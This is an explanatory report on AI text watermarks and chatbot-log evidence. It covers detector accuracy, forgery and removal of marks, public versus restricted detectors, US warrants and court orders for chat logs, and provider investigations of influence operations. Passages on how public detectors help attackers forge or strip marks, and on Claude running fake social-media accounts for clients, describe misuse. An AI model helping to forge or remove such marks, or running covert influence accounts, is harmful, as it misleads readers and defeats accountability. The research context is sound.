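A translation carries the full mark, even though its facts and opinions all come from the original. *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a law firm's note in The Pulse, warns that a brief that a lawyer wrote and Claude only proofread may carry the same kind of mark as one Claude wrote from scratch, but Anthropic says that light corrections may leave too little of the mark to detect.

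Both can be right, because detection depends on the length of the text. Suppose one token in 20 of a proofread text was an even choice between two words, and the rest were fixed. By the earlier formula for Gumbel-max sampling, a 400-token post would have an average z-score of 0.5, far below the 2.33 needed for a 1% false-positive rate. A 10,000-token brief with the same share of choices would average 2.5 and often produce a match.

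How much a match matters in court depends on the judge's rules. The Pulse explains that some judges require lawyers to disclose any use of AI, while others require them to certify that they have checked the facts and citations. A match is relevant to the first rule but is almost no help in showing whether a lawyer followed the second. The Pulse also quotes Mauro Messias, a lawyer and engineer, who points out that the legal products Harvey and Legora run on Claude. A lawyer could therefore file a marked brief without ever opening Claude.

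The EU's AI Act doesn't require text to be marked when AI only helps with standard editing. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude's watermark can flag such text anyway, while a fully AI-written article can appear without a label. Edwards replies that the Act doesn't forbid marking edited text, and that banning it would leave the rule of little use. She thinks the greater danger is what people will infer from a mark. Platforms might treat its presence or absence as evidence that a text is deceptive or even untrue. According to a UK parliamentary briefing she cites, no major platform had begun filtering posts by watermark as of early 2026.

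People can also forge watermarks, so a match could implicate a provider or user who had nothing to do with the text. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, finds that the marks best able to survive editing are more open to false attribution, while signed metadata is very hard to forge but easy to remove. Combining them doesn't fully solve the problem. Puccetti is mainly concerned about providers being falsely blamed, but a forged account-level mark would implicate a customer.

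### Which claims outsiders can test

Users and providers made many conflicting claims about watermarks in August 2026. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) sorts these claims by the evidence needed to settle them. Anyone can test some with public tools, while others depend on data or access that only the provider can supply. Settling the rest would require independent bodies that don't exist yet.

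They also distinguish a method from a company's implementation of it. Google has published SynthID-Text, so researchers can test it on open models, but the results don't show how Anthropic has set up its own version. The table summarises the main conclusions.

| Disputed question | Evidence needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mark add hidden characters or extra tokens? | The text and its token count | Anyone |
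| Does it make the writing worse? | Matching outputs with and without the mark | Anyone for the method, the provider for the product |
| Is it easy to remove? | A standard set of editing tests | Anyone for the method, the provider for the product |
| How often does it flag human writing that the model edited? | Detector results on such writing | The provider, or anyone with a detector that reports scores |
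| How many people will it wrongly flag? | Published thresholds and error rates | The provider, with independent checks |
| Does it identify users? | An audit of the keys | An independent auditor |

Outsiders have checked Claude's text for hidden characters, and what they found agrees with Anthropic's account.

In published tests, marks of this kind tend to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. This contradicts both the critics who called the mark easy to remove and those who called it inescapable, two claims that Nemecek and colleagues point out can't both be true. But each complaint may be fair for a different user, since someone who knows about the mark and wants to remove it often can, while someone who has never heard of it will leave it in.

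Studies have found that AI detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often, but those detectors judge style and tend to flag predictable wording. A watermark detector tests for a key, so the finding doesn't directly apply to it. Non-native speakers could still receive more matches if they use AI more often to translate or polish their work, and those matches would be correct.

### Testing SynthID-Text on prose and code

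To test the quality claims, Nemecek and colleagues ran SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended prompts three times. Two of the answers used the same random seed, one with the watermark and one without. The third, also without the watermark, used a different seed to show how much ordinary answers vary. Before starting, they decided how small a difference would count as no real change.

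The watermark affected the prose no more than a new seed did. Marked answers were 0.3% more predictable on average, as measured by another model, while changing the seed on Llama shifted predictability by 1.5%. When an AI judge compared unlabeled pairs of marked and unmarked answers, the marked ones won 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, counting ties as half a win.

For code, the models wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems.

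| Share of programs that passed their tests | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| With the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Without it | 61.4% | 63.8% |

Gemma's difference is within the range of chance, but Llama's loss of 3.1 percentage points isn't. The users who worried about code may therefore have been right, though the loss is small. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, which shows how little room there often was for the key to change the code.

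The watermark was hard to detect in code. The detector's AUC was 0.55 for Gemma's code and 0.57 for Llama's, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for their prose. A match in a short program is therefore very weak evidence, and a negative result means almost nothing.

Even for prose, the detector found only 39% of marked 200-token passages and 56–59% of 400-token ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. Meta's researchers found 89% of 200-token answers with the same published method and a stricter threshold. The two teams used different models, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of the scores rather than the trained detector that Google also provides. The same method's results can therefore vary widely with the model and the detector.

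The quality results have similar limits. They come from two fairly small models given English prompts, and an AI judged the prose. They make it unlikely that the method itself does much harm to writing, but Claude wasn't one of the models tested.

### One shared key or one for each customer

Some users doubt Anthropic's assurance that its watermark doesn't identify them. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside test can settle whether it does, because that depends on how the company assigns its keys.

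If each customer had a separate key, the company could identify the customer by trying every key, but the public detector could give the same answer as it would with one shared key. Even if Anthropic released more text, inspecting it would prove neither the company's assurance nor its critics' suspicion.

This argument is convincing for anyone who has only a few texts and a yes-or-no detector, but "no outside test" may be too strong. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell accounts apart by their watermarks, and it worked only when the accounts had separate keys. An outsider could open several accounts, collect thousands of answers to the same prompts and look for the same effect. However, Aremu and colleagues showed the effect for one green-list method, not for SynthID-Text.

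A positive result from such a test would be strong evidence that customers have separate keys, but a negative result wouldn't prove that they all share one. The method might hide the difference too well to detect, or the company might give separate keys only to customers outside the test. An auditor who could inspect the keys and the program that assigns them would have a much better chance of confirming Anthropic's assurance.

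### Five proposed remedies

Nemecek and colleagues propose five changes:

1. Providers should release matching outputs with and without the watermark, along with a detector that reports a score as well as a verdict.
2. Providers should disclose the watermark's version and strength. They should also say whether they turn it off where the model has little choice of words, and for how much of their output.
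3. Accredited auditors should inspect how providers assign and protect their keys. Providers should publish their detectors' error rates, and people should be able to dispute a match without relying on the provider alone.
4. Everyone should test watermarks under a shared protocol that reports results separately for different languages and types of text.
5. Providers should offer a common way to submit a text to any of their detectors and receive a score with a stated error rate.

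A provider could make the first two changes on its own. Producing matching outputs mostly requires running the model with the watermark switched off, so Nemecek and colleagues regard the lack of such outputs as a choice. Disclosing the settings would also show how much a negative result proves. For example, if a provider turns off the watermark for most code, a program without it could easily have come from that provider.

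The audits, the protocol and the common interface require cooperation between companies and regulators. Until there are auditors and an independent way to dispute matches, someone who receives a false match can challenge it only with the tools of the company that produced the match.

### Who can run the detectors

In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise…*, Byrne (2026) quotes Aaronson as saying he was "gratified" that the EU's marking law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. OpenAI offers its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations.

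Anthropic's list of eligible organisations is longer. As well as regulators, police and journalists, it includes independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil-society groups, but not private individuals or lawyers. A university could therefore check a student's essay for Claude's mark, but the student might be unable to repeat the test. The clinic's lawyer and the person accused of writing the post would face the same problem.

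With a public detector, the student could test essays written before chatbots existed. If several of those matched, the accusation would look much weaker. The student could also remove a quotation from the disputed essay and see how the result changed. Neither test would prove who wrote the essay, but both would check whether the match meant what the university claimed.

Relying on the provider also creates a conflict of interest. If the clinic sued Anthropic over the post, Anthropic would control the only test for its own watermark. Sending a text to the provider may also be a problem if it is a medical record or a confidential legal document.

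The case for restricting access to a detector is that people could use a public one to remove or forge marks more effectively. A public detector would also help employers and governments screen large numbers of texts, whether or not the results justified any action. Restricting access reduces these risks, but in many disputes it leaves the provider as the only party able to check for a mark.

### How much a public detector helps attackers

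Milis, Sander and colleagues from Meta and the University of Maryland measured the first of these risks in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026). They compared attackers who had no detector with attackers who could use one. Some detectors returned only a yes or no, and others gave detailed scores.

Detailed detector scores helped attackers a great deal, especially with forgery, and Milis and colleagues rule out publishing a fully transparent detector. A yes-or-no answer gave forgers almost no advantage. It helped people remove a mark with somewhat less damage to the text, but ordinary rewriting could often remove the mark without a detector.

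This is a problem for Nemecek and colleagues, who want detectors to report scores so that outsiders can test them properly. They also consider a compromise in which the public gets a yes or no and only accredited testers see the scores. The accused would still depend on finding an accredited expert.

Milis and colleagues propose publishing half of the watermark. The provider uses two independent keys, one public and one secret, and picks one at random for each token. Anyone can test for the public key. In unaltered text, both halves of the mark should be about equally strong. Someone who uses the public detector to alter the text tends to change one half more than the other, and the provider can test for that imbalance.

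The provider's own verdict depends on two tests. If each has a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, about two in 1,000 unmarked texts will be wrongly flagged, either as carrying a watermark or as having had one removed. A genuine marked text also has about a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly called a forgery.

The defence caught most forgeries by attackers who considered only the public detector. Attackers who also planned for the second test did better, and a substantial share of their forgeries passed in the most permissive setting, where the detector showed detailed scores. The researchers tested their own watermarks on open models, so the results don't measure the risk for Claude or ChatGPT.

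A public half-mark is also harder to detect. If only half the tokens carry the public signal, the earlier Gumbel-max formula implies that the public test needs about four times as much text as a test for an ordinary single-key mark. The clinic post could be too short for the public test even if the provider could easily detect the mark with its own test.

This design would help the accused, but they would still depend partly on the provider. If the public detector found a match and the provider said someone had forged it, only the provider could check the secret half, so it would still have the final say in disputed cases.

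### Checking the provider's answer

Cryptography offers another way to check a result. *DHMark* (2026), a paper on public-key watermarks, distinguishes public detection from public verifiability. Public detection means anyone can run the test. Public verifiability also requires that running the test doesn't let people create valid marks, since a mark anyone can create doesn't show who issued it.

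*DHMark* describes an existing proposal, PVMark, in which the provider keeps its key secret but proves that it ran the detector correctly. PVMark uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone confirm a calculation without seeing the secret numbers used in it. This would stop a provider from inventing a verdict, but it wouldn't show that the false-positive rate was low enough or that a person whose text matched had done anything wrong.

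Other researchers have tried to encode a digital signature in the choice of words, so that anyone could verify it but only the provider could create it. Milis and colleagues conclude that no such scheme is yet simultaneously fast, publicly verifiable and able to survive editing.

### Asking every provider

Even if every detector were public, someone with an anonymous text would have to know which ones to try. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies serving the same open model, each marking its text with its own key. A reader would have to run the text through a hundred separate detectors.

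Puccetti suggests a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, that providers could choose to join. A person would submit a text once. The verifier would look for signed metadata and, if it found none, send the text to each participating provider's detector. In a looser version, several trusted organisations would offer the same service, so providers would have to agree on fewer standards. Puccetti wrote the study as an independent expert, so these aren't official Commission plans.

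A central verifier that runs many detectors would need each one to be much stricter. If a hundred detectors each had an independent false-positive rate of 1%, about 63% of unmarked texts would match at least one. Keeping the overall rate near 1% would require a rate of about 0.01% for each detector, which would then miss more short or edited texts.

It would give the clinic's lawyer and the accused the same answer, which neither can easily get today. But the providers would still run the detectors behind it, so both sides would also need the published error rates and independent audits that Nemecek and colleagues propose.

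## How investigators and courts obtain AI conversations

At best, a watermark detector can lead the clinic's lawyer to a company. To learn which account produced the post, the lawyer needs the company to search its log, and companies normally refuse to disclose a user's data without a legal demand. In the United States, police use subpoenas and warrants, while private litigants use subpoenas and discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

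### The Maine warrant

In October 2025, Forbes reported on a newly unsealed warrant from Maine, calling it the first known federal warrant for user data from OpenAI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published an excerpt of the article.

According to heise's *Precedent*, agents from the US Department of Homeland Security had been trying since 2019 to identify the person running at least 15 dark-web forums, some of which contained child sexual abuse material. The forums had at least 300,000 users. An undercover agent chatted with the administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers.

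Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* describes two of these exchanges. One started with a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. In the other, ChatGPT had written part of a comic poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump, and the administrator pasted it into the chat. Neither exchange was related to the alleged crimes.

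The agents quoted this material in a sworn statement and obtained a warrant for data on the matching user. They wanted the user's other conversations, the names and addresses on the account, and any payment details. OpenAI sent an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

The agents did not need the spreadsheet. The suspect had told the undercover agent that he had lived in Germany for seven years, that his father had served in Afghanistan, and that he had tried to get a job with the military. Military recruiters confirmed some of the details, including that an applicant had at first been over the weight limit. These clues, similar to the Tuesday appointment and the hygienist's name in the clinic post, led the agents to a man whom prosecutors then charged.

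The heise headline on the case credits the ChatGPT data with identifying the administrator, but the article explains that the agents didn't rely on it. Gizmodo reported that the department had not asked OpenAI for identifying information, which conflicts with Forbes's list of what the warrant demanded. The case shows that a court was willing to issue a warrant based on a chatbot's words, but not that those words would have been enough to find the suspect.

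### Starting from an account or from a text

Most demands for user data start from a known person or account. When the FBI wanted a suspect's prompts to xAI's chatbot Grok, it already knew who the suspect was and could specify the account, so xAI only had to look up that account's records.

The Maine agents started with a text, and OpenAI had to find out which account it belonged to. The obvious way to do that is to compare the text with every user's stored chats. Pfefferkorn calls this kind of demand a "reverse prompt warrant" in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, an analysis published at Stanford.

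The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to rest on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. It also requires particularity, meaning the warrant must describe exactly what officers may search and seize. A reverse warrant has difficulty meeting both requirements because it can expose people nobody had reason to suspect.

Pfefferkorn nevertheless thinks the Maine warrant was properly limited. It sought only the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy answers, and the agents had ample grounds to connect that user with the forums. The long answers identify the account better than the prompt does. Several Star Trek fans may have typed the question about Sherlock Holmes, but a long answer is practically unique when a model draws its words at random.

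The same distinction would apply to the clinic post. A warrant for the account that received all 300 words would probably match one conversation, plus those of any readers who had pasted the post into a chatbot. A warrant for everyone who asked a chatbot to write a complaint about a dentist could match thousands.

However, a demand that produces only one name may still require a search of everyone's chats. Pfefferkorn's defence of the Maine warrant depends on how little data it was designed to extract. Someone who believes that searching everyone's chats for a passage intrudes on every user's privacy would object to the warrant too, no matter how distinctive the passage was.

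Pfefferkorn worries mainly about the warrants that may follow. Prosecutors could look for a judge who will approve a broader warrant, and a gag order could keep users from learning about it in time to object. It is unclear whether OpenAI would fight a warrant based on prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status.

### Keyword and geofence warrants

Police have used reverse warrants against Google for years. One type, the keyword warrant, requires Google to identify everyone who searched for a particular phrase. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a street address where someone later set a fire. The people identified might include the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

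A geofence warrant asks whose phones were in a particular area at a particular time. The US Supreme Court ruled on one in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant with three steps:

1. Google supplied anonymised location data for every phone it had recorded within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it.
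2. The police narrowed the list, and Google supplied more anonymised data on the remaining phones, covering two hours and places outside the original area.
3. The police narrowed the list again, and Google identified the remaining users. There were three, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

The court held that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though the data covered only a short period. It rejected the government's argument based on the third-party doctrine, under which people can lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company, because users don't share their location with Google in the ordinary sense of wanting someone there to see it. The court also compared the data to emails and documents, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

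This reasoning seems to apply at least as well to chatbot conversations, which are more like documents than map coordinates are. But the case was not about chatbots. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains that the court also left lower courts to decide whether the warrant had met the probable cause and particularity requirements.

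Legal scholars disagree about whether reverse searches violate the Fourth Amendment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that they probably do. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) argues that a geofence warrant can be valid if its limits on time and area are narrow enough. The court rejected Kerr's other argument, that obtaining Chatrie's data was probably not a search, but it did not reject his argument about narrow warrants.

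If Kerr is right about geofences, requiring a match to a long passage could keep a search of chat logs similarly narrow. A court could also borrow the steps from Chatrie's case by having the provider first report how many accounts matched, then name a user only if exactly one did.

The law on keyword warrants is also unsettled. In October 2026, Google was contesting one that Las Vegas police had obtained in a homicide investigation, according to Barrientos's *Google Fights Las Vegas Warrant Targeting Keyword Search Data*.

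Companies can also limit such searches by changing what they store. Geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, and Google later changed how it stored location history so that it could no longer comply with them. An AI company could similarly leave conversations on its customers' own servers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do for some businesses.

### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

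The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, restricts when companies that carry or store electronic messages may disclose them and sets out what the government must do to obtain them. Congress passed it long before companies offered AI chatbots, so it is debatable whether a prompt counts as a communication.

In the March 2026 lecture *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn argues that the law covers both prompts and answers. The surveillance-law experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell had already argued from the law's history that a message can be a communication without a second person to receive it. Pfefferkorn adds that courts have treated the data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end.

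The Act applies to companies that let people send messages and companies that store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn thinks AI companies belong to at least one of these groups. The Maine agents apparently agreed, since their sworn statement cited the Act's rules on both, but Pfefferkorn admits they may just have copied the citations from a standard form for email warrants.

Even if the Act covers chatbots, it may not authorise a search that starts from a text. Ohm argues that it probably doesn't authorise any reverse search. The Act could therefore protect chatbot conversations without giving agents who cite it in a reverse prompt warrant the power to search everyone's.

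In December 2026, Judge Corley of the federal court in Northern California found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Survivors of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence over the shooter's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI had cited the Act among its reasons for keeping the chat logs sealed.

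Corley ordered the logs released on 8 December, apart from conversations about weapons and explosives. The judge also noted that press reports had already revealed many of the chats, and that neither the Canadian police nor the province had asked for secrecy. OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy and didn't meet it. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the Act can ever cover chatbots, and another company could make a better argument for secrecy.

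Whether the Act covers ChatGPT may matter more to private litigants than to the police. OpenAI already requires a warrant before it gives US police the content of a chat, and *Chatrie* gives users a constitutional argument for the same protection. xAI requires only "appropriate legal process", which could be a subpoena. In civil cases, US courts have generally read the Act as forbidding providers to give private litigants the contents of messages, even under a subpoena. If the Act covers ChatGPT, the clinic's lawyer might get an account holder's name from OpenAI but not the conversation.

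### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, requires US agencies to provide enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". An email address would normally do this, but a passage of text might not.

The policy contained the same phrase in October 2025, when the Maine warrant became public. OpenAI had apparently complied with that warrant, which suggests that it accepts sufficiently distinctive text as a way to identify an account. Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI can find the one account behind a particular exchange, it can probably also list every account that entered a given prompt. Listing many accounts would conflict with the policy, but OpenAI can change its own policy.

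OpenAI accepts a subpoena for non-content data, such as a name or payment record, but requires a warrant for prompts and answers. Its policy doesn't address requests that start from a text and seek the person who generated it. If police asked only for the name of whoever generated the clinic post, they would be requesting non-content data, but OpenAI would have to search the content of people's chats to find it.

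OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days at the government's request and can extend this by another 90 days, which gives police time to get a warrant before a deleted chat disappears. It notifies users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, such as a danger to someone. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, OpenAI may disclose data without a warrant.

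OpenAI published a separate procedure for private litigants in April 2026. In the US, they need a subpoena or order from one of two California courts, or one from elsewhere that a California court has recognised. OpenAI asks them to identify the account, for example by its email address, and warns that a name, phone number or internet address may not be enough. The clinic's lawyer has none of these details. A judge could still order a search for the post, but OpenAI would probably object.

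If the lawyer already suspected someone and sued them, OpenAI might refuse to help until the lawyer had tried to get the chats from that person. It would also try to notify the user first, so a hygienist who had written the complaint could ask a court to block the request.

### How many requests providers receive

Government requests are growing quickly but are still rare compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use these services. The newest figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

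| Provider and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 71 to 794 in a year and a half. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data for 62 of 75 content requests, 146 of 224 non-content requests and one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received but only seven of the 20 others.

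These counts leave out civil subpoenas, and the companies report US national-security requests separately, in broad ranges. The counts also don't distinguish requests that named an account from requests that quoted a text, so they don't show whether warrants like the one in Maine remained rare or became routine.

### Civil lawsuits and seized devices

In several well-known cases from 2026, the people seeking the chats already knew whose they wanted. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are one example. Another is a case a woman brought against OpenAI in San Francisco in April, saying her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge gave OpenAI a few days to send the man's chat logs to her lawyers. OpenAI is a defendant in both examples, which makes it easier for a court to order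 disclosure than when the company is not a party to the case.

In June, a New York state judge cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI for a user's chats in a private lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). The judge ruled that the chats were legal research and work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, which the other side normally can't see.

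A federal judge in New York had ruled differently on similar material in February. FBI agents had seized a defendant's devices, which held 31 documents he had produced with an AI tool to organise his thoughts before speaking to his lawyers. According to Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers*, the judge rejected his claims that attorney–client privilege and the work-product rule protected the documents. One case was civil and the other criminal, and neither ruling binds the other court.

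The seizure also shows that investigators who already know whose devices to search may not need to get the conversations from the provider. A copy on a user's laptop can remain after the provider deletes its own.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The largest known court-ordered disclosure of chatbot logs came in a case in which The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The news organisations wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT's answers drew on their articles, not to identify anyone.

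OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, but then wanted to hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce the whole sample. The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025).

OpenAI argued that the order endangered its users' privacy, but Wang replied that the company had not explained how, given that the court's protective order limits what the lawyers can do with the material (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). The news organisations' case for the full sample was also reasonable, since letting OpenAI make a selection would have let the defendant decide which evidence was relevant.

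Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users, and that anonymisation could not be trusted to protect them. Lermen and colleagues' success in identifying scientists from redacted interviews gives the second objection some support. People tell chatbots about their jobs, families and illnesses, and those details remain after their names are removed.

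The protective order restricts who can read the conversations and for what purpose, but it doesn't make the people who wrote them harder to identify. Users therefore have to trust the lawyers as well as the software that removed the names.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026 (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). Whitford (2026) saw the outcome as a warning to AI companies that their users' privacy won't necessarily protect chat logs from discovery (*US court fight over ChatGPT discovery shows limits of privacy defense*).

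The copyright case also shows one way companies can search logs by their wording. In September 2026, Microsoft told the court about a comparison of 8.2 million Copilot chatbot conversations with the plaintiffs' publications. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* that 59,545 of the conversations, about 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content. Microsoft used the result to argue that copying was rare. Finding the clinic post would take the same kind of comparison, with one forum post instead of the newspapers' archives.

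In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI denies the accusations and says it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). In early November, the court had not yet ruled on the copyright claims. If OpenAI does have such tools, it could probably also use them to find the clinic post, provided the conversation was still in its log.

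## Tracing misuse to its source

Providers can search their own logs without a warrant. OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse, ban the accounts they hold responsible and release reports on some cases. In these reports, the published text is often only a small part of the evidence.

### Influence campaigns

Careless operators sometimes reveal that they used a chatbot. In 2024, OpenAI investigated the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian propaganda operation, and found that the tags on a web article included a reply from OpenAI's model to the operator. Any reader could tell from the reply that a chatbot had written the tags, but only OpenAI could look for the account that had generated them.

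OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes an account that connected IUVM with STORM-2035, another Iranian operation that earlier reports had treated as separate. The account generated English articles for an IUVM website and French texts for a website linked to STORM-2035, so an outsider comparing the two sites would have had little evidence of a connection.

The operator also seems to have reworded the texts before publishing them. OpenAI's models compared a stored output with a published version and classified the published one as very likely a rewrite. Comparing two texts is much easier than searching a whole log by meaning, the method Krishna and colleagues proposed. OpenAI reported no similarity score and no comparison with other articles on the same subject, so outsiders can't judge how strong the match was.

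OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. Most of the posts were in English, and the operators had told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian. This may have fooled readers, but OpenAI could see that the prompts were in Russian.

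ChatGPT had not written the institute's website, so OpenAI needed other evidence. Of the 36 articles it checked on the site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Another page referred to Germany's traffic-light coalition, named after its parties' colours, as the "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so someone had probably machine-translated the page from one of them.

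Outsiders could find clues like these without OpenAI's help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* adds that the website listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The link to Russia came from the chat records. Even with those records, OpenAI couldn't determine how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

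OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers two more successful campaigns. A Russian group that OpenAI called "Dark Clark" ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America, through an invented leader named Mia Clark. The group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI didn't see the group generate campaign material.

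Much of what the center published was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). A watermark detector would have found nothing in this research because people had written it themselves. The internal reports were far more useful because they discussed pay scales and hiring and firing decisions, which convinced OpenAI that the group probably controlled the center and wasn't just working for it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). By comparison, the clinic's accuser left only one 300-word post.

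But a log records what users claim as well as what they do. This group's operators reported that in May 2026 they had posed as an education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools by email to hold events that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, which supports the claim. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warns against accepting their reports at face value.

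The Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT to improve long articles and to write pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names, in about a dozen outlets. Anyone who knew the names could have found the articles with a web search, so the total doesn't establish that the campaign used ChatGPT on every article.

OpenAI did not name the outlets. The American broadcaster NPR identified two, Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, so readers can check some of the articles but not the total.

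The identities of the Russian and Iranian operators are not public. Johnson notes that the Russian group asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. That suggests a connection but could also reflect curiosity about a rival. Both groups used VPNs, which hide a user's real internet address, and people speak Russian and Persian in many countries, so the language of the prompts is not enough to establish where the accounts originated. In its August report on the Burke Institute, OpenAI called a Russian origin "very likely" without explaining what other account or network data supported this. Publishing such details would help the next group avoid detection, but without them outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgement.

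Anthropic described a comparable operation in *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025). A commercial group used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or comment on other people's posts. A like contains no words, so analyzing published text could not trace it to a model, but the conversations with Claude recorded the decisions. Anthropic thought the operation resembled state-backed campaigns but had not confirmed that a government was involved.

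### Resold access

A provider's log may lead to the account of a reseller whose customers are the people using the model. Unauthorised resellers offer access to Claude at steep discounts, and their customers' requests can appear to Anthropic to come from the resellers' accounts and servers.

Anthropic tried to get around this by marking prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on a developer's computer and sends requests to Claude. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) describes what an independent developer known as Thereallo found after taking apart version 2.1.196 of the program in mid-2026.

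The program's prompts included a line such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." A hidden function could change the Unicode characters in this line while leaving it looking like ordinary English. The changes depended on the gateway (the server address to which the program sent its requests) and on whether the computer's time zone was either Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi. If a reseller's gateway passed the prompt on unchanged, Anthropic would receive this information about the customer's computer along with the reseller's account details.

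The function marked the inputs that Claude Code sent to Anthropic. It added nothing to Claude's replies, so it couldn't help anyone trace code or prose that a user later published. Claude's text watermark is a separate system.

An Anthropic engineer confirmed on X that the marker was an experiment the company had launched in March to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. The experiment therefore can't have been a response to the US government's decision on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models, as Malwarebytes speculated it may have been. Anthropic quickly removed the code after the discovery but, as of 7 July, had not published a detailed explanation.

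The main objection was to the secrecy. Malwarebytes argues that developers who give Claude Code access to their files and command line don't expect a hidden channel. Alibaba banned the tool in response. *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users*, an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, also raises privacy and surveillance concerns, but it is a poor source because its AI-generated explanation describes an unrelated workplace dispute.

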